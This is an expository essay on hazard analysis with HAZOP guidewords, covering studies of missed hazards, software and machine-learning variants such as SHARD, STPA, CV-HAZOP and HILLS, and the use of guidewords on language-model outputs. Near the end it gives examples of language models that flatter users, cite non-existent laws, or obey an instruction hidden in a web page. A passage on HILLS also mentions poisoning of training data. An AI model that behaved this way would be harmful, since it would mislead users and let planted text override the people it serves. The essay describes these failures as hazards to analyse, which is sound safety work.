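Maintenance errors, operators' misjudgments of the state of the process, and design errors were the hardest contributors to identify. These look more like gaps in scope or in the stated intent than missing guidewords. A HAZOP team can apply "other than" to a maintenance step if it studies maintenance, but a design error may be part of the intent that the team takes as its baseline.

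This is indirect evidence about HAZOP, since the published totals combine four methods. Suokas and Pyy also knew about the accidents when they estimated what the methods would have found, so hindsight could well have made some contributors look easier to identify than they would have been.

### Estimating the hazards that nobody listed

Caseley and colleagues tried to estimate missed hazards without waiting for accidents. They used a British defence project in which two contractors were competing to supply the same equipment for a vehicle. Both contractors used HAZOP along with checklists and experience from similar projects. At the end of the assessment phase, one had listed 40 hazards and the other 41, and an independent auditor judged that 35 hazards appeared on both lists.

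The researchers borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. Biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, and then see how many of the next catch have tags. If N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two catches and N₁₂ is the number of animals in both, the estimated population is

N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂.

For the two contractors, this gives 40 × 41 / 35, or about 46.9 hazards. Together they listed 46, so the estimate implies that they missed only about one. Individually, one contractor found about 85% of the estimated total and the other about 88%.

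The result is less reassuring than it looks, because the formula assumes that the two searches are independent. If another 20 hazards involved an element that neither contractor thought to list, neither would find them, the three numbers in the formula would stay the same, and the estimate would still be 46.9. The method can detect hazards that one team happened to overlook, but not a gap that both teams share. If both teams used the same list of guidewords, a missing guideword would be such a gap.

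The estimate was also unstable. Halfway through the assessment phase, a different auditor had found only 22 matches between lists of 45 and 33 hazards for the basic system, which gives an estimate of 67.5 hazards. Some of the later agreement may reflect better analysis, but the auditors had to decide for themselves when two differently worded hazards were the same. At one point, only one contractor had listed excessive vibration and only the other had listed inadequate ventilation, though neither hazard is obscure.

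### A diverter, a tank and three valves and pipes

Individual cases can't tell us how often HAZOPs miss deviations, but they can show how a guideword helped a team. Crawley describes a successful example from a 1984 HAZOP of the drilling system for the Clyde oil platform in the North Sea. The design included a diverter to vent high-pressure gas from shallow pockets, where the surrounding rock is too weak to contain it. The diverter could send the gas in either of two directions. While applying "as well as", the team realised that the pipework would erode at the bends. The team also judged the design unreliable, and the engineers replaced it with a single vent line, which Crawley says was the first in the world.

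He adds that the Macondo well, where the Deepwater Horizon rig was lost in 2010, had a similar two-way diverter. He thinks the Clyde findings could have reduced the damage there.

The case is good evidence that a qualitative guideword can lead a team to a serious problem that "more flow" might not suggest, but it doesn't show that the team needed "as well as" to find it. Crawley's own grid for drilling includes erosion as a parameter and pairs it with "more", so a team using that grid could have found the same problem by considering "more erosion".

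His main example of a probable miss is the collapse of a saline water tank on an offshore platform. Two tanks shared a vent. The flow into the upper one had roughly doubled over five years, and operators were using the overflow pipe to control its level because the level controller was unreliable. During an upset, water got into the vent line and formed a temporary seal. This kept air from entering freely, and the resulting vacuum collapsed one of the tanks.

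The investigators rejected several explanations before they did a HAZOP on the drawings. When they applied one guideword, which Crawley does not identify, a team member slowly worked out that the slope of the vent line could trap water and create a vacuum. Yet Crawley thinks an ordinary HAZOP would "probably not" have found the problem.

Both judgements can be right. The investigators knew the tank had collapsed and had spoken to the operators, whereas a design team would have seen an intact tank with a normal flow. Since a guideword led the investigators to the answer, a miss by an earlier team would probably have been a failed prompt. Alternatively, the altered method of control might have been outside the scope of the study. Crawley says a review of the changes to the plant might have caught the problem.

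Crawley gives three more examples, two of which he blames on badly specified hardware. In a drain on a refrigeration system, the spring that closed a non-return valve was stronger than the pressure that should have opened it, so no oil could drain. In a much larger valve, a spring apparently changed stiffness in the cold, and the valve moved slightly towards its closed position. In the third example, a pipe on a steam ejector froze on a very cold night. He puts the chance that a HAZOP would discover this problem at about 50%.

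None of these needed a new guideword. "No flow" describes the blocked drain, "less" describes the partly closed valve, and "lower temperature" leads to the frozen pipe. But the drawing symbol did not show the drain valve's style, so a team could have asked about "no flow" and still had no reason to suspect the spring.

These cases also weaken a calculation by Crawley, who notes that some problems come up twice, under different combinations of parameter and guideword. If a team has a chance F of missing such a problem each time, its chance of missing it both times is F², or 4% when F is 20%. This assumes that the two misses are independent, but a team that relies on the same uninformative symbol is likely to make the same mistake twice.

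### What practitioners blame

HAZOP practitioners mostly attribute missed deviations to causes other than the guidewords. In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013) draws on his own experience to discuss failures of leadership and organisation. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of studies, says that when its HAZOPs missed scenarios, the client had usually declined to have start-up, shutdown and maintenance studied. If so, most of the missed scenarios were outside the scope of the studies. However, the institute has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells those additional studies, and it gives no count of cases.

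Baybutt's 2015 critique is more critical of the method. Besides the limitations of guidewords, Primatech's summary lists a lack of guidance on finding causes, difficulty with hazards from chemical reactions, and the focus on deviations itself. The summary doesn't include how many missed scenarios each weakness accounts for, so it supports the view that guidewords cause some misses but doesn't show that they cause a large share.

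Pasman and Rogers say in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks* that early comparisons with other methods showed that HAZOP represented human error and organisational failure poorly. This agrees with the lower Finnish figures for people and management. Crawley thinks teams spend too little time on past incidents and recommends that they study accident databases beforehand.

Leveson argues that HAZOP and similar tools rest on assumptions about what causes accidents, and that these assumptions are no longer complete. If she is right, comparisons based on deviations would not count some hazards as misses, because no component departs from its intent in those cases.

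### Language models as the study team

Automation offers another way to separate the causes of missed deviations, since a program can apply every guideword to every listed element. If it still misses deviations, skipped guidewords are not the reason. Researchers have been trying to automate HAZOP since the 1980s. Pasman and Rogers report that, for one system built on fixed rules and cause-and-effect diagrams, reviewers judged only about 10% to 30% of its scenarios correct and useful. Developers of other systems claimed much better results, but nobody had tested all the systems on the same plant.

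More recent trials use large language models, which can fill in a worksheet from written instructions. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping diagram and a standardised prompt. They compared each model's worksheets with one that experts had prepared.

The models scored above 86% on similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, with an average of 34.3 per worksheet, but even if 37% of them were valid, that would be fewer than 13. The safeguards were mostly procedural, such as instructions to staff, and varied little.

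The gap between the similarity and validity scores is a reason for caution in measuring HAZOP quality. Worksheets use a small stock of phrases, so a false entry about a failed pump can closely resemble a true one. A high similarity score may mean only that a model has learned how worksheets are worded. The validity score is more informative, but it measures only false entries, so a model could make none and still miss half of the real deviations.

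*AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, looks at both problems. The researchers gave a language model worked examples and step-by-step instructions, then used it to study a portable water-production system. Experts on the system assessed the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of the results. The researchers see a role for such models in the early stages of a study, but their abstract doesn't report what share of deviations the model found or missed.

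Commercial tools have had similar trouble with false entries. *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) reviewed 18 products, only two of which used artificial intelligence. One of these was based on a language model. Its users complained about invented content, and its accuracy fell when the process differed from the examples supplied with it. The Chemical Engineer's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes the development of what appears to be the same tool. Better instructions greatly improved the results within a week, but some false entries always remained, such as failures that were not credible.

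All of these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. The abstracts of the two 2026 papers give no breakdown by guideword, so they provide no evidence that false entries or misses are more common under "as well as", "part of" or "other than". There is reason to expect this, because a model given "other than" has to come up with the deviation itself, whereas a prompt such as "more pressure" already specifies it.

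"Other than" usually produces few entries, so a raw count of errors by guideword could make it look safer than "no" or "more". Researchers would have to report, for each word, the share of the model's entries that were valid and the share of real deviations that it found. They would also need more than one expert worksheet to compare against. If the experts ran out of ideas under "other than", a real deviation that the model found there would appear to be made up.

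## Word sets rewritten for software and learned components

Most of the hazards those studies missed were in plants with pipes, valves and people. When computers began to run such plants, engineers doubted that guidewords chosen for fluids would suit data. A liquid can flow backward or pick up impurities, but the meaning of "reverse" or "as well as" is less obvious for a number in a computer's memory.

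According to Pumfrey, ICI's Computer Hazard and Operability Study (CHAZOP) used a checklist instead of guidewords. One of the company's groups derived the questions from its large database of incidents and accidents. From 1988, ICI applied the checklist to every new computerised control on its sites. The questions covered topics such as the power supply and the control of code, and Pumfrey considers them too high-level for a general analysis of computer safety.

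A past failure justifies each question on such a list, but the list has no question about a new type of failure until it has happened.

Burns and Pitblado stayed closer to HAZOP in 1993. They proposed a conventional study of the plant, a second study of the control computer's signals and actions, and a third study covering the information people receive and what they do with it. The second study used only "no", "more", "less" and "wrong", so the analyst has to use "wrong" to think of any deviation that the other eight standard words would prompt, such as a valve receiving the right command ten seconds late.

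Functional failure analysis, the aerospace technique with three prompts, shows how engineers can read such a broad term too narrowly. Its third prompt, "function provided incorrectly", should include bad timing. But Pumfrey knew of no good published guidance on applying it to software, and he observed that engineers mostly seemed to take it to mean "function delivers wrong value". Engineers who read it that way would not ask about a correct value that arrives too late.

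### A value delivered at a time

Pumfrey wanted guidewords with a firmer basis. SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), the HAZOP variant he developed in the 1990s, treats a computer as a provider of services. A service is the delivery of a particular value within a particular interval. For example, an electronic gauge on the refuelling ship might have to report the tank's level to within 100 litres once a second.

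Suppose the correct values form a set V and the service is due between times t₁ and t₂. If the computer delivers value v at time t, the five SHARD guidewords are:

- omission: the computer delivers nothing;
- commission: it delivers something when nothing is due;
- early: t is before t₁;
- late: t is after t₂;
- value: v is not in V.

Two words apply if a reading is both late and wrong. A service defined this way has only a value and a time, so nothing else can go wrong with it. If the gauge sends its reading to the wrong display, for instance, that is an omission at one display and a commission at the other.

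The five words are therefore exhaustive, but they divide the possibilities unevenly. Four of them concern whether and when the data arrive, and "value" covers every error in the content. A gauge that reads too high makes the crew stop pumping early, while one that reads too low could make them overfill the tank. "More" and "less" would separate these two errors, but SHARD puts both under "value".

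Two earlier classifications that Pumfrey drew on handled the leftover cases differently. Ezhilchelvan and Shrivastava arranged failures in a hierarchy, where each class belongs to the wider classes below it:

| Class | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Omission | No service |
| Value | Wrong value at the right time |
| Timing | Right value at the wrong time |
| Emission | An expected response with the wrong value, the wrong time or both |
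| Byzantine | Every way the component can fail |

An omission counts as both a timing failure, because the value arrives infinitely late, and a value failure, because the value is null. The hierarchy is exhaustive by definition because "Byzantine" is a catch-all.

A good new guideword can take a recognisable type of failure out of the catch-all and give the team a prompt for it. For example, an emission failure involves a response that somebody expected, so a message that nobody expected can only be classed as Byzantine, the residual class. Pumfrey added "commission" to his list to cover this kind of failure.

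Bondavalli and Simoncini instead divided wrong values by whether the recipient can detect them. The ship's tank holds 20 cubic metres, so a reading of 35 would be "coarse" because the display could reject it as impossible. A reading of 12 when the tank contains 18 would be "subtle". The distinction matters for safety because software can respond to an error it detects, but it is less useful for thinking of subtle errors.

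### SHARD's trials

Pumfrey reports four main case studies and a smaller industrial trial by Chris Harper, formerly of British Aerospace Airbus.

| System | Who did the analysis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control on a frigate | Pumfrey and two engineers | About 70 entries in 15 pages; project pressures prevented completion |
| Aircraft test and maintenance functions | Team of five | Seven data flows in two days; confirmed a suspected hazard missing from an earlier analysis |
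| Computer-assisted brakes | Two researchers, about 300 hours | 73 deviations on nine main data flows |
| Missile interlock on a frigate | Mainly two company engineers | Company memo recommending SHARD |
| Partly completed Airbus design | Harper | Found a problem that the project itself did not discover until rig testing |

Harper calculated that his analysis cost less than 1/25 as much as the redevelopment needed because a problem was discovered late. Pumfrey calls these figures distorted because they depend so heavily on that one problem.

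The aircraft trial is the most useful for choosing between general and specific words. At that stage, SHARD analysts were supposed to build a table of precise guidewords for each project, based on the type of data and how programs exchanged it. For a store of data that one program writes and others read, "omission" became "no update" and "late" became "old data". The team took a long time to agree on its table, then kept finding situations the words did not fit. Each time they revised the table, they had to go back over finished pages. They said they would rather have used the general failure classes and worked out what each one meant for each flow.

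The team also thought that the standard HAZOP words would have been less relevant and probably more work, but they had not tried those words on the same system. Others still find the standard words usable for computers. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies HAZOP to the controls of a dam's spillway gates, and lists "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" among the standard guidewords. According to the paper, the guidewords can express deviations in sensor readings, control signals and actuator responses. The reason to replace the standard words is therefore mainly to give analysts better prompts, since the standard words can already classify errors in data.

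For the seven flows it examined, the aircraft team found every safety-related failure that an earlier functional failure analysis had listed. But some members had helped prepare that analysis, so they already knew its conclusions. None of the trials measured how many deviations SHARD missed. Pumfrey explains why it would be difficult to compare two methods fairly. If the same people use both, they carry ideas from the first analysis into the second, and if different people use them, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analysts' skill.

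The trials also changed how SHARD treated wrong values. The method began with two words for them, one for detectable errors and one for undetectable ones. The aircraft team found this confusing, because "detectable" could mean that somebody could build a detector or that the design already had one. The brake study then showed that omissions and late messages can also be detectable or undetectable. Pumfrey moved detectability into its own column and merged the two words into "value".

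This made the worksheet more logical, but it left "value", the broadest guideword, with no subdivisions. Pumfrey suggests total, partial, single, repeated and periodic variants of "omission", but none for "value", because value errors are "so application specific that no additional generic prompts have been identified".

### Any scrambled sequence

In the missile interlock trial, Pumfrey found that omission and commission can together represent any corrupted sequence of messages, while timing words cannot always do so. Deleting messages (omission) and inserting others (commission) can turn any sequence into any other, if necessary by replacing the whole sequence. "Early" and "late" only move messages that are present, so they cannot turn ABC into AB or ABBC.

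A less powerful description is sometimes more helpful. If the sequence ABCD arrives as ABDC, Pumfrey thinks it is much more natural to say that C is late than to record an omission and a commission. "Late" also suggests a single cause, such as a slow connection, while two separate entries might suggest two faults.

The same thing happens in software that runs in fixed cycles. If a message arrives so late that it falls into the next cycle, Pumfrey counts it as an omission from the first cycle and a commission in the second. This classification is consistent, but a team has to remember that both rows can have the same cause.

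### Four kinds of unsafe command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on Leveson's theory that accidents result from inadequate control. Its main guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Analysts first decide which losses to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then look for commands that could be unsafe, and finally for scenarios that could lead to a loss.

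*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four types of hazardous control action. The table's examples apply them to a command that opens a train's doors.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| A command required for safety is not given | Doors stay shut during a fire at a station |
| An unsafe command is given | Doors open while the train is moving |
| A potentially safe command comes too early or too late | Doors open just before the train stops |
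| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Doors close before everyone has escaped |

Supporters of STPA often describe the four types as complete, and a short argument supports this. In any situation, a controller either gives a command or does not. If not giving it causes a hazard, the first type applies. If giving it causes a hazard, the second type applies, as long as "unsafe" includes commands with the wrong content, such as an order to brake too gently. A command to open the doors just before the train stops is "too early", but it also fits the second type because it is unsafe while the train is moving. The first two types therefore cover every case, and the third and fourth are useful extra prompts.

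"Given" and "not given" are exhaustive because the second covers everything the first leaves out, as with "more" and "anything else", so this proves less than it seems to. Wrong content has no type of its own and falls under "unsafe command given", much as it falls under "value" in SHARD.

Most of the analyst's work is thinking of the situations in which a command would be hazardous. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* divides the hazardous control action "Operator provides open train door command when train is moving" into four parts: the controller (operator), the type (provides), the command (open train door) and the context (when train is moving). STPA supplies a fixed list only for the type. An analyst who never imagines a train that has stopped short of the platform will not find that hazard, even though the type "provides" covers it.

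Some practitioners make a more modest claim. 向山 (2025), a Japanese note on the method, says that filling in this kind of template is fairly mechanical and so ensures exhaustiveness to some degree. Without it, someone looking for scenarios in a control diagram could take too narrow a view or leave large gaps. It is plausible that the template prompts analysts to consider scenarios they might otherwise miss. Completeness still seems to be a problem later in the analysis, however. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, says that one goal of his newer, formal approach is to let reviewers check whether the scenarios are complete and find gaps.

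STPA has an important advantage that its four types alone do not show, which is that an analyst judges a command by whether it leads to a hazard, so a command can be unsafe even when the equipment works as designed. At Moerdijk, closing the gas discharge while the reactor was producing gas would count as an unsafe command. The analyst would still have to think of that context, which would have been hard when nobody expected a reaction.

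STPA also takes a lot of time and expertise. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes using language models to automate part of a modified version of STPA for products with machine-learning components, while people oversee the critical steps. It is a position paper, so the savings it describes are expected rather than demonstrated. A trial would need to show that the models fill in the template faster and also suggest contexts that experienced analysts miss.

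### CV-HAZOP and its 947 entries

A program that recognises objects in camera images is harder to analyse than a gauge because its designers cannot describe every image it might receive, though they can say what the right answer is for a particular one. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, point out that there are about 10^739,811 possible greyscale images of just 640 by 480 pixels. They wanted a way to decide which difficult situations a set of test images should include.

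They began with a model of how information gets from a scene to the program. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, and interacts with objects before it reaches the camera. The camera's optics and electronics turn it into data, which an algorithm processes. The model has seven locations, including one for interactions between objects, with 52 parameters in total.

Zendel and colleagues kept the seven basic guidewords and added ten more for space and time. Some of the ten were the standard timing words, and others were new, such as "close/remote", "in front of/behind" and "spatial periodic" (a regular pattern). Applying 17 guidewords to 52 parameters gives 884 combinations. Several contributors worked through each location separately, then compared their results. They ended up with 947 meaningful entries, more than the number of combinations, because one combination could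 produce several. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, for example, more light sources than expected could overexpose the whole image or remove shadows that an algorithm relies on.

The guidewords have a slightly different meaning here. Nobody designs the weather or the position of the sun, so "more" means more than expected instead of more than intended. This is a sensible extension of HAZOP, but it makes the results depend on what the experts consider normal. A team used to roads in Austria might expect different light than a team in northern Norway would.

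"Other than" is still on the list, where it means that the camera encounters a completely different situation. However, people who use the finished checklist work from its entries and do not need to apply the guidewords again. If none of the experts thought of a situation under "other than", the checklist has no entry for it.

Zendel and colleagues aimed for "an exhaustive checklist" to ensure that test data is complete. They tested six algorithms that estimate depth from pairs of images, and found that the listed hazards clearly reduced performance. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017) later tested nine algorithms and found that images containing hazards tended to be the difficult ones. These results are good evidence that the entries describe real problems, but they don't show that the list is complete. Researchers could test completeness by collecting images on which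 the algorithms failed and counting the failures that no entry explains.

The list's history also counts against calling it exhaustive, because each new hazard was missing from the earlier version. In an article about the project, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger invite other people to extend the list, and Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, puts the total at over 1,000. A list that keeps growing is still probably more useful than one that nobody updates.

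Because the checklist has a separate entry for each hazard, researchers can use it to see which hazards a set of test images lacks, which they couldn't do with a catch-all like "anything else". Zendel et al. checked five well-known collections this way and published a list of missing test cases.

### HILLS and the inside of a neural network

CV-HAZOP mostly examines what reaches a vision program. Other researchers asked what could go wrong inside such a program or while people build it, and the standard guidewords seemed to offer little help. In 2018, *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* concluded that HAZOP did not seem applicable to vehicles without modification, because the standard had no guidewords for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle.

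*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) introduced the HILLS method. Its example is an underwater robot that finds a dock by using a neural network to recognise objects in camera images. HILLS has three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the machine-learning model, and the inside of the model. At the second level, HILLS redefines "more" and "less" to refer to amounts of data, and "part of" to refer to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. It also adds five guidewords for the two machine-learning levels. The last column of the table compares these with the standard words.

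| HILLS guideword | Meaning | Closest standard guideword |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong setting or data value | Other than |
| Invalid | Invalid value or flow of data, perhaps in conflict with other components | Other than |
| Incomplete | Incomplete data value | Part of |
| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data | Part of |
| Perturbed | An outside attacker has altered the data | None |

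"Perturbed" is the most original of these, although it describes a cause instead of a type of deviation, since an attacker and a dirty lens could change an image in the same way. The word is still useful because safety engineers might otherwise consider only accidents and overlook sabotage. When the researchers applied it to data collection, they identified the possibility that somebody could poison the training data.

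"Wrong" is much less consistent. When the researchers applied it to labelling, they got "wrong label", which pointed to human error and to checking the labels as a remedy. When they applied it to the layers that extract features from an image, they got "wrong extracting", with "wrong outputs" as the consequence. A reader learns little more from that entry than that the network fails when part of it fails. The listed causes, such as an unsuitable setting, are not much more specific.

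A team can apply the same guideword to a neural network's output and to its layers, but only the output has a clear design intent. A person can look at a photograph of a dock and say that its label should be "dock". Nobody specifies what each layer should compute, since training determines that, and a new guideword cannot provide the missing baseline.

A related problem arises if the designers specify only an overall success rate. One safeguard in HILLS is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above a certain level. If that level were 99%, the network could miss one dock in every 100 without deviating from the design intent, even though the miss could cause a collision. The team would need to treat each recognition as a separate element, just as it would need to examine fluctuations in a flow whose average is correct.

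HILLS is meant to "exhaustively cover all potential hazards", but its creators also call the choice of guidewords quite subjective. They demonstrated it on one robot and did not compare the results with a separate list of failures. The example is useful evidence that the new words can produce plausible entries, but it does not show that they cover every hazard.

### What a catch-all and a checklist each cost

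Software engineers have mostly dealt with the leftover deviations by putting them into a broad class such as "wrong value", or by dividing them into a long list of specific problems. The broad class is easy to write down and never needs revising, but it leaves the team to think of the actual errors during the study.

The class also tends to grow. SHARD's "value" originally referred only to data. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) adapts SHARD to a robot that assists women during breast scans, and widens "value" to include physical output. Its examples are misinterpreted sensor data, incorrect movement parameters and excessive force. These three failures pose very different problems for a patient, and the ordinary guideword "more" would have picked out excessive force. The paper acknowledges that the analysis depends on how creatively people apply the guidewords.

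A checklist helps more during the study but takes far more work to prepare. Zendel and colleagues report that CV-HAZOP took nine experts a year. That effort may be worthwhile when hundreds of groups need to test similar vision programs, but hardly anyone could devote that much work to a single robot. Somebody also has to maintain the checklist, and users may assume that anything not listed is unimportant. People made a similar mistake with the incomplete diagrams of car faults.

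Another option is to keep "other than" but define it precisely for each feature of a design, which makes it a much better prompt than "wrong". *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* does this for software diagrams. For the recipient of a message, "other than" means that the message goes to the wrong object. For a condition, it means that the software treats a false condition as true, or the reverse.

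But a precise definition can leave out some errors. For the contents of a message, the same paper defines "other than" as the wrong type or number of parameters. Suppose a robot that helps patients walk receives the instruction "sit" instead of "stand". The message has the right type and number of parameters, and the value is neither too high nor too low. None of the guidewords for message contents fits, although that is the most obvious place to record the error. An analyst could still record it in a different row, as an unexpected message.

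Precise definitions don't make analysts work alike either. In one of the paper's three robot projects, the analyst considered 1,397 possible deviations in messages and found a meaning for 589 of them, or 42%. In another, a different analyst considered 2,196 and found a meaning for only 87, or 4%. The robots and their diagrams differed, so the analysts may not be responsible for the whole gap, but it is very large for two projects that used the same guideword table and that the paper describes as similar in complexity.

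Sometimes a team can avoid listing the leftover deviations by assuming the worst. Pumfrey did this for an aircraft's cockpit displays, where critical software shared processors with less critical software. He assumed that the less critical programs would always behave in the worst conceivable way, then looked for evidence that they still could not interfere with the critical software. "Byzantine" is a useful category here because, if the protection holds under that assumption, the argument does not depend on the team having imagined every fault.

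This approach needs a barrier that works whatever the fault is, and preferably a safe state to fall back on. The cockpit system could blank its screens and hand over to a standby unit, but a walking robot that is holding up a patient cannot safely switch itself off.

For a single system without such a barrier, the aircraft trial suggests starting with a few general words. The team should expect to spend much of its time on "value", asking what a plausible wrong version of each kind of content would be. A checklist makes more sense where many teams build similar systems and can add the failures they discover.

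Researchers are still inventing new sets of guidewords. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes tests for people who make safety decisions about the most advanced AI systems. In one, they have 90 minutes to apply the guidewords "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if", without automated assistance, to find "defeaters" (reasons to doubt a safety claim) that nobody has recorded. In another, they look for two or three errors deliberately planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are. An examiner can score the search for planted errors exactly, but not the search for defeaters, because nobody knows how many unrecorded defeaters there are.

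## Applying the guidewords to generative models

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or code in response to a request. The same language model may receive some requests with one right answer and others with thousands of acceptable ones. An analyst can therefore keep the model the same, change only what people want from it, and see how much the guidewords depend on the intent.

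### Summarising a patient's record

Suppose a patient takes ten drugs and is allergic to penicillin. A hospital asks a language model to read the patient's record and state every current drug, every dose and every allergy, and nothing else. The intent is then a definite set of facts. If R is that set and S is the set of facts in the model's summary, four of the guidewords have exact meanings:

- "no": S is empty;
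- "part of": S contains some of R and nothing else;
- "as well as": S contains all of R and something else;
- "other than": S contains none of R but does contain something else.

Describing a summary that leaves out one drug and invents another requires both "part of" and "as well as". The other guidewords apply to single facts, or to the timing and order of events.

| Guideword | Applied to | Deviation |
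|---|---|---|
| No | Allergies | Model leaves out the allergies altogether |
| More | Dose | 50 mg instead of 5 mg |
| Less | Dose | 0.5 mg instead of 5 mg |
| As well as | Drug list | A drug that the patient has never taken |
| Part of | Drug list | Nine of the ten drugs |
| Reverse | Allergy | "No penicillin allergy" |
| Other than | Drug name | Nifedipine instead of ibuprofen |
| Early | Time of writing | Model writes the summary an hour before the scheduled time and misses a new prescription |
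| Late | Time of delivery | Summary arrives a day after the patient's next appointment |
| Before | Dose changes | Model places a cut to 2.5 mg before the original 5 mg, so it gives 5 mg as the current dose |
| After | Doctor's reading | Doctor reads the summary after signing a new prescription |

The nifedipine error is a real case from *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in three AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. A patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but a scribe instead listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. This is an "other than" error in the drug's name, but in the list as a whole it is one missing drug and one extra drug.

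Researchers already measure two of these deviations, under the names recall and precision. Recall is the share of R that appears in S, so a missing drug lowers it. Precision is the share of S that belongs to R, so an invented drug lowers it. If the model lists eight drugs and seven are right, its precision is 7/8, or 87.5%, and its recall is 7/10, or 70%.

*Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested how well several language models listed patients' drugs from records in different formats. Average precision was at least as high as average recall in all 20 combinations of model and format, so the models left drugs out more often than they invented them. The smaller models did worse once a patient took more than about seven to ten drugs.

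Even this intent is not fully defined. In the same tests, one model sometimes added a catalogue code to the name of a correct drug. The scoring required an exact match, so it counted the drug as missing and the version with the code as invented. A hospital would have to decide what counts as the same drug before anyone could apply "part of" or "as well as" reliably.

The fixed words are useful here because people and programs easily overlook what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines language models that check AI-written clinical notes against a transcript. One set of instructions for such a checker covers five of the guidewords in other terms. It lists invented content ("as well as"), a denied symptom that the note asserts ("reverse"), nausea in place of dizziness ("other than"), an uncle's illness attributed to the father ("other than", applied to the person),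 and wrong quantities ("more" or "less"). But it tells the checker to consider each thing in the note that is worded differently from the transcript. This does not cover a missing drug, because the drug is not in the note. The paper calls this "omission blindness". A checker that also applied "part of" would have to look in the note for each fact in the transcript.

The standard guidewords can also separate errors that a shorter list combines. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* compared summaries of newborns' hospital stays with the full charts, using a list of clinician-defined fields. It sorted errors into omissions, unsupported assertions and contradictions. The first two match "part of" and "as well as". A contradiction could be a dose that is too high, a dose that is too low, a reversed allergy or the wrong drug, and each of these has a different guideword.

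Naming a deviation does not explain it, however. In *RxEval* (2026), language models had to choose drugs for patients, and in 137 cases two Gemini models chose a drug despite a recorded allergy to it. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the models avoided every such drug in 117 of those cases (85%), so they had apparently overlooked the allergies in a long record rather than lacked medical knowledge. "As well as" or "other than" could have led a team to consider that a model might choose a forbidden drug, but the team would still have had to think of the cause.

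### An open conversation

Now suppose the same model holds open conversations with the public, and its developer wants it to be helpful and harmless. Three of the many ways for it to fail are:

- flattery: a user describes a plan to put all their savings into a café, and the model praises it although the user's own figures predict a loss;
- a fluent falsehood: a user asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit, and the model cites a law that does not exist;
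- a hidden instruction: a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the model obeys a sentence in the page that tells it to recommend a certain product.

A team could again apply all eleven words.

| Guideword | Deviation |
|---|---|
| No | Model does not answer |
| More | Answer is far too long |
| Less | Answer is too short to be useful |
| As well as | Model answers well but also reveals someone's address |
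| Part of | Model answers one of the user's two questions |
| Reverse | User asks how to calm a frightened child, and the advice would frighten the child more |
| Other than | Flattery, a fluent falsehood, or obedience to a hidden instruction |
| Early | Model answers before the user has finished explaining |
| Late | Model takes so long that the user gives up |
| Before | Model recommends a meal before asking about allergies |
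| After | Model gives a safety warning after the steps it applies to |

This table is as full as the first one, but most of its rows rely on standards that the developer never set. Nobody specified how long an answer should be, so two team members could disagree about whether an answer is "more". In the record example, anyone would agree that 50 mg is more than 5 mg.

The row for "other than" is the biggest problem. All three failures fit the guideword's strict definition, because the user gets something other than the help they wanted, but their remedies have little in common. The developer might reduce flattery by changing which answers it rewards in training, reduce false citations by having the model look up its sources, and guard against hidden instructions by separating the user's request from the text of documents. A worksheet with one entry for "unhelpful answer" would not lead to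 any of these remedies.

Flattery can be described as "more" praise, and the hidden instruction as coming from a source "other than" the right one, but only after someone has added to the intent. To call the praise excessive, the team needs a rule such as "agree with the user only as far as the evidence allows". To call the source wrong, it needs a rule about who may give the model instructions. The second rule might come from HAZOP itself, since the source is one of the four elements that BSI suggests for every node. A team that asked about the source of the model's instructions could find the problem with web pages quite easily.

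### How the intent limits the words

The grid can separate two deviations only if they involve different elements or different guidewords. With n elements and eleven guidewords, there are at most 11n cells. The record example has ten drug names, ten doses and one allergy, which makes 21 elements and 231 cells without counting the list as a whole or the timing. If "helpful and harmless" is a single element, the conversation has 11 cells for everything that could go wrong.

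The words also differ in how much they need from the intent. "No" requires only that something should happen, which is why it works even for a vague intent. "More" and "less" need a limit, "part of" needs a list of parts, "reverse" needs an opposite, and the timing words need a schedule or an order. "Other than" needs only a judgement that the intention failed and something else happened. If the intent has no limits, parts or order, most of the other words have little to work with, and nearly every failure ends up under "other than". **With a vague enough intent, "other than" becomes a catch-all even on its strict definition.**

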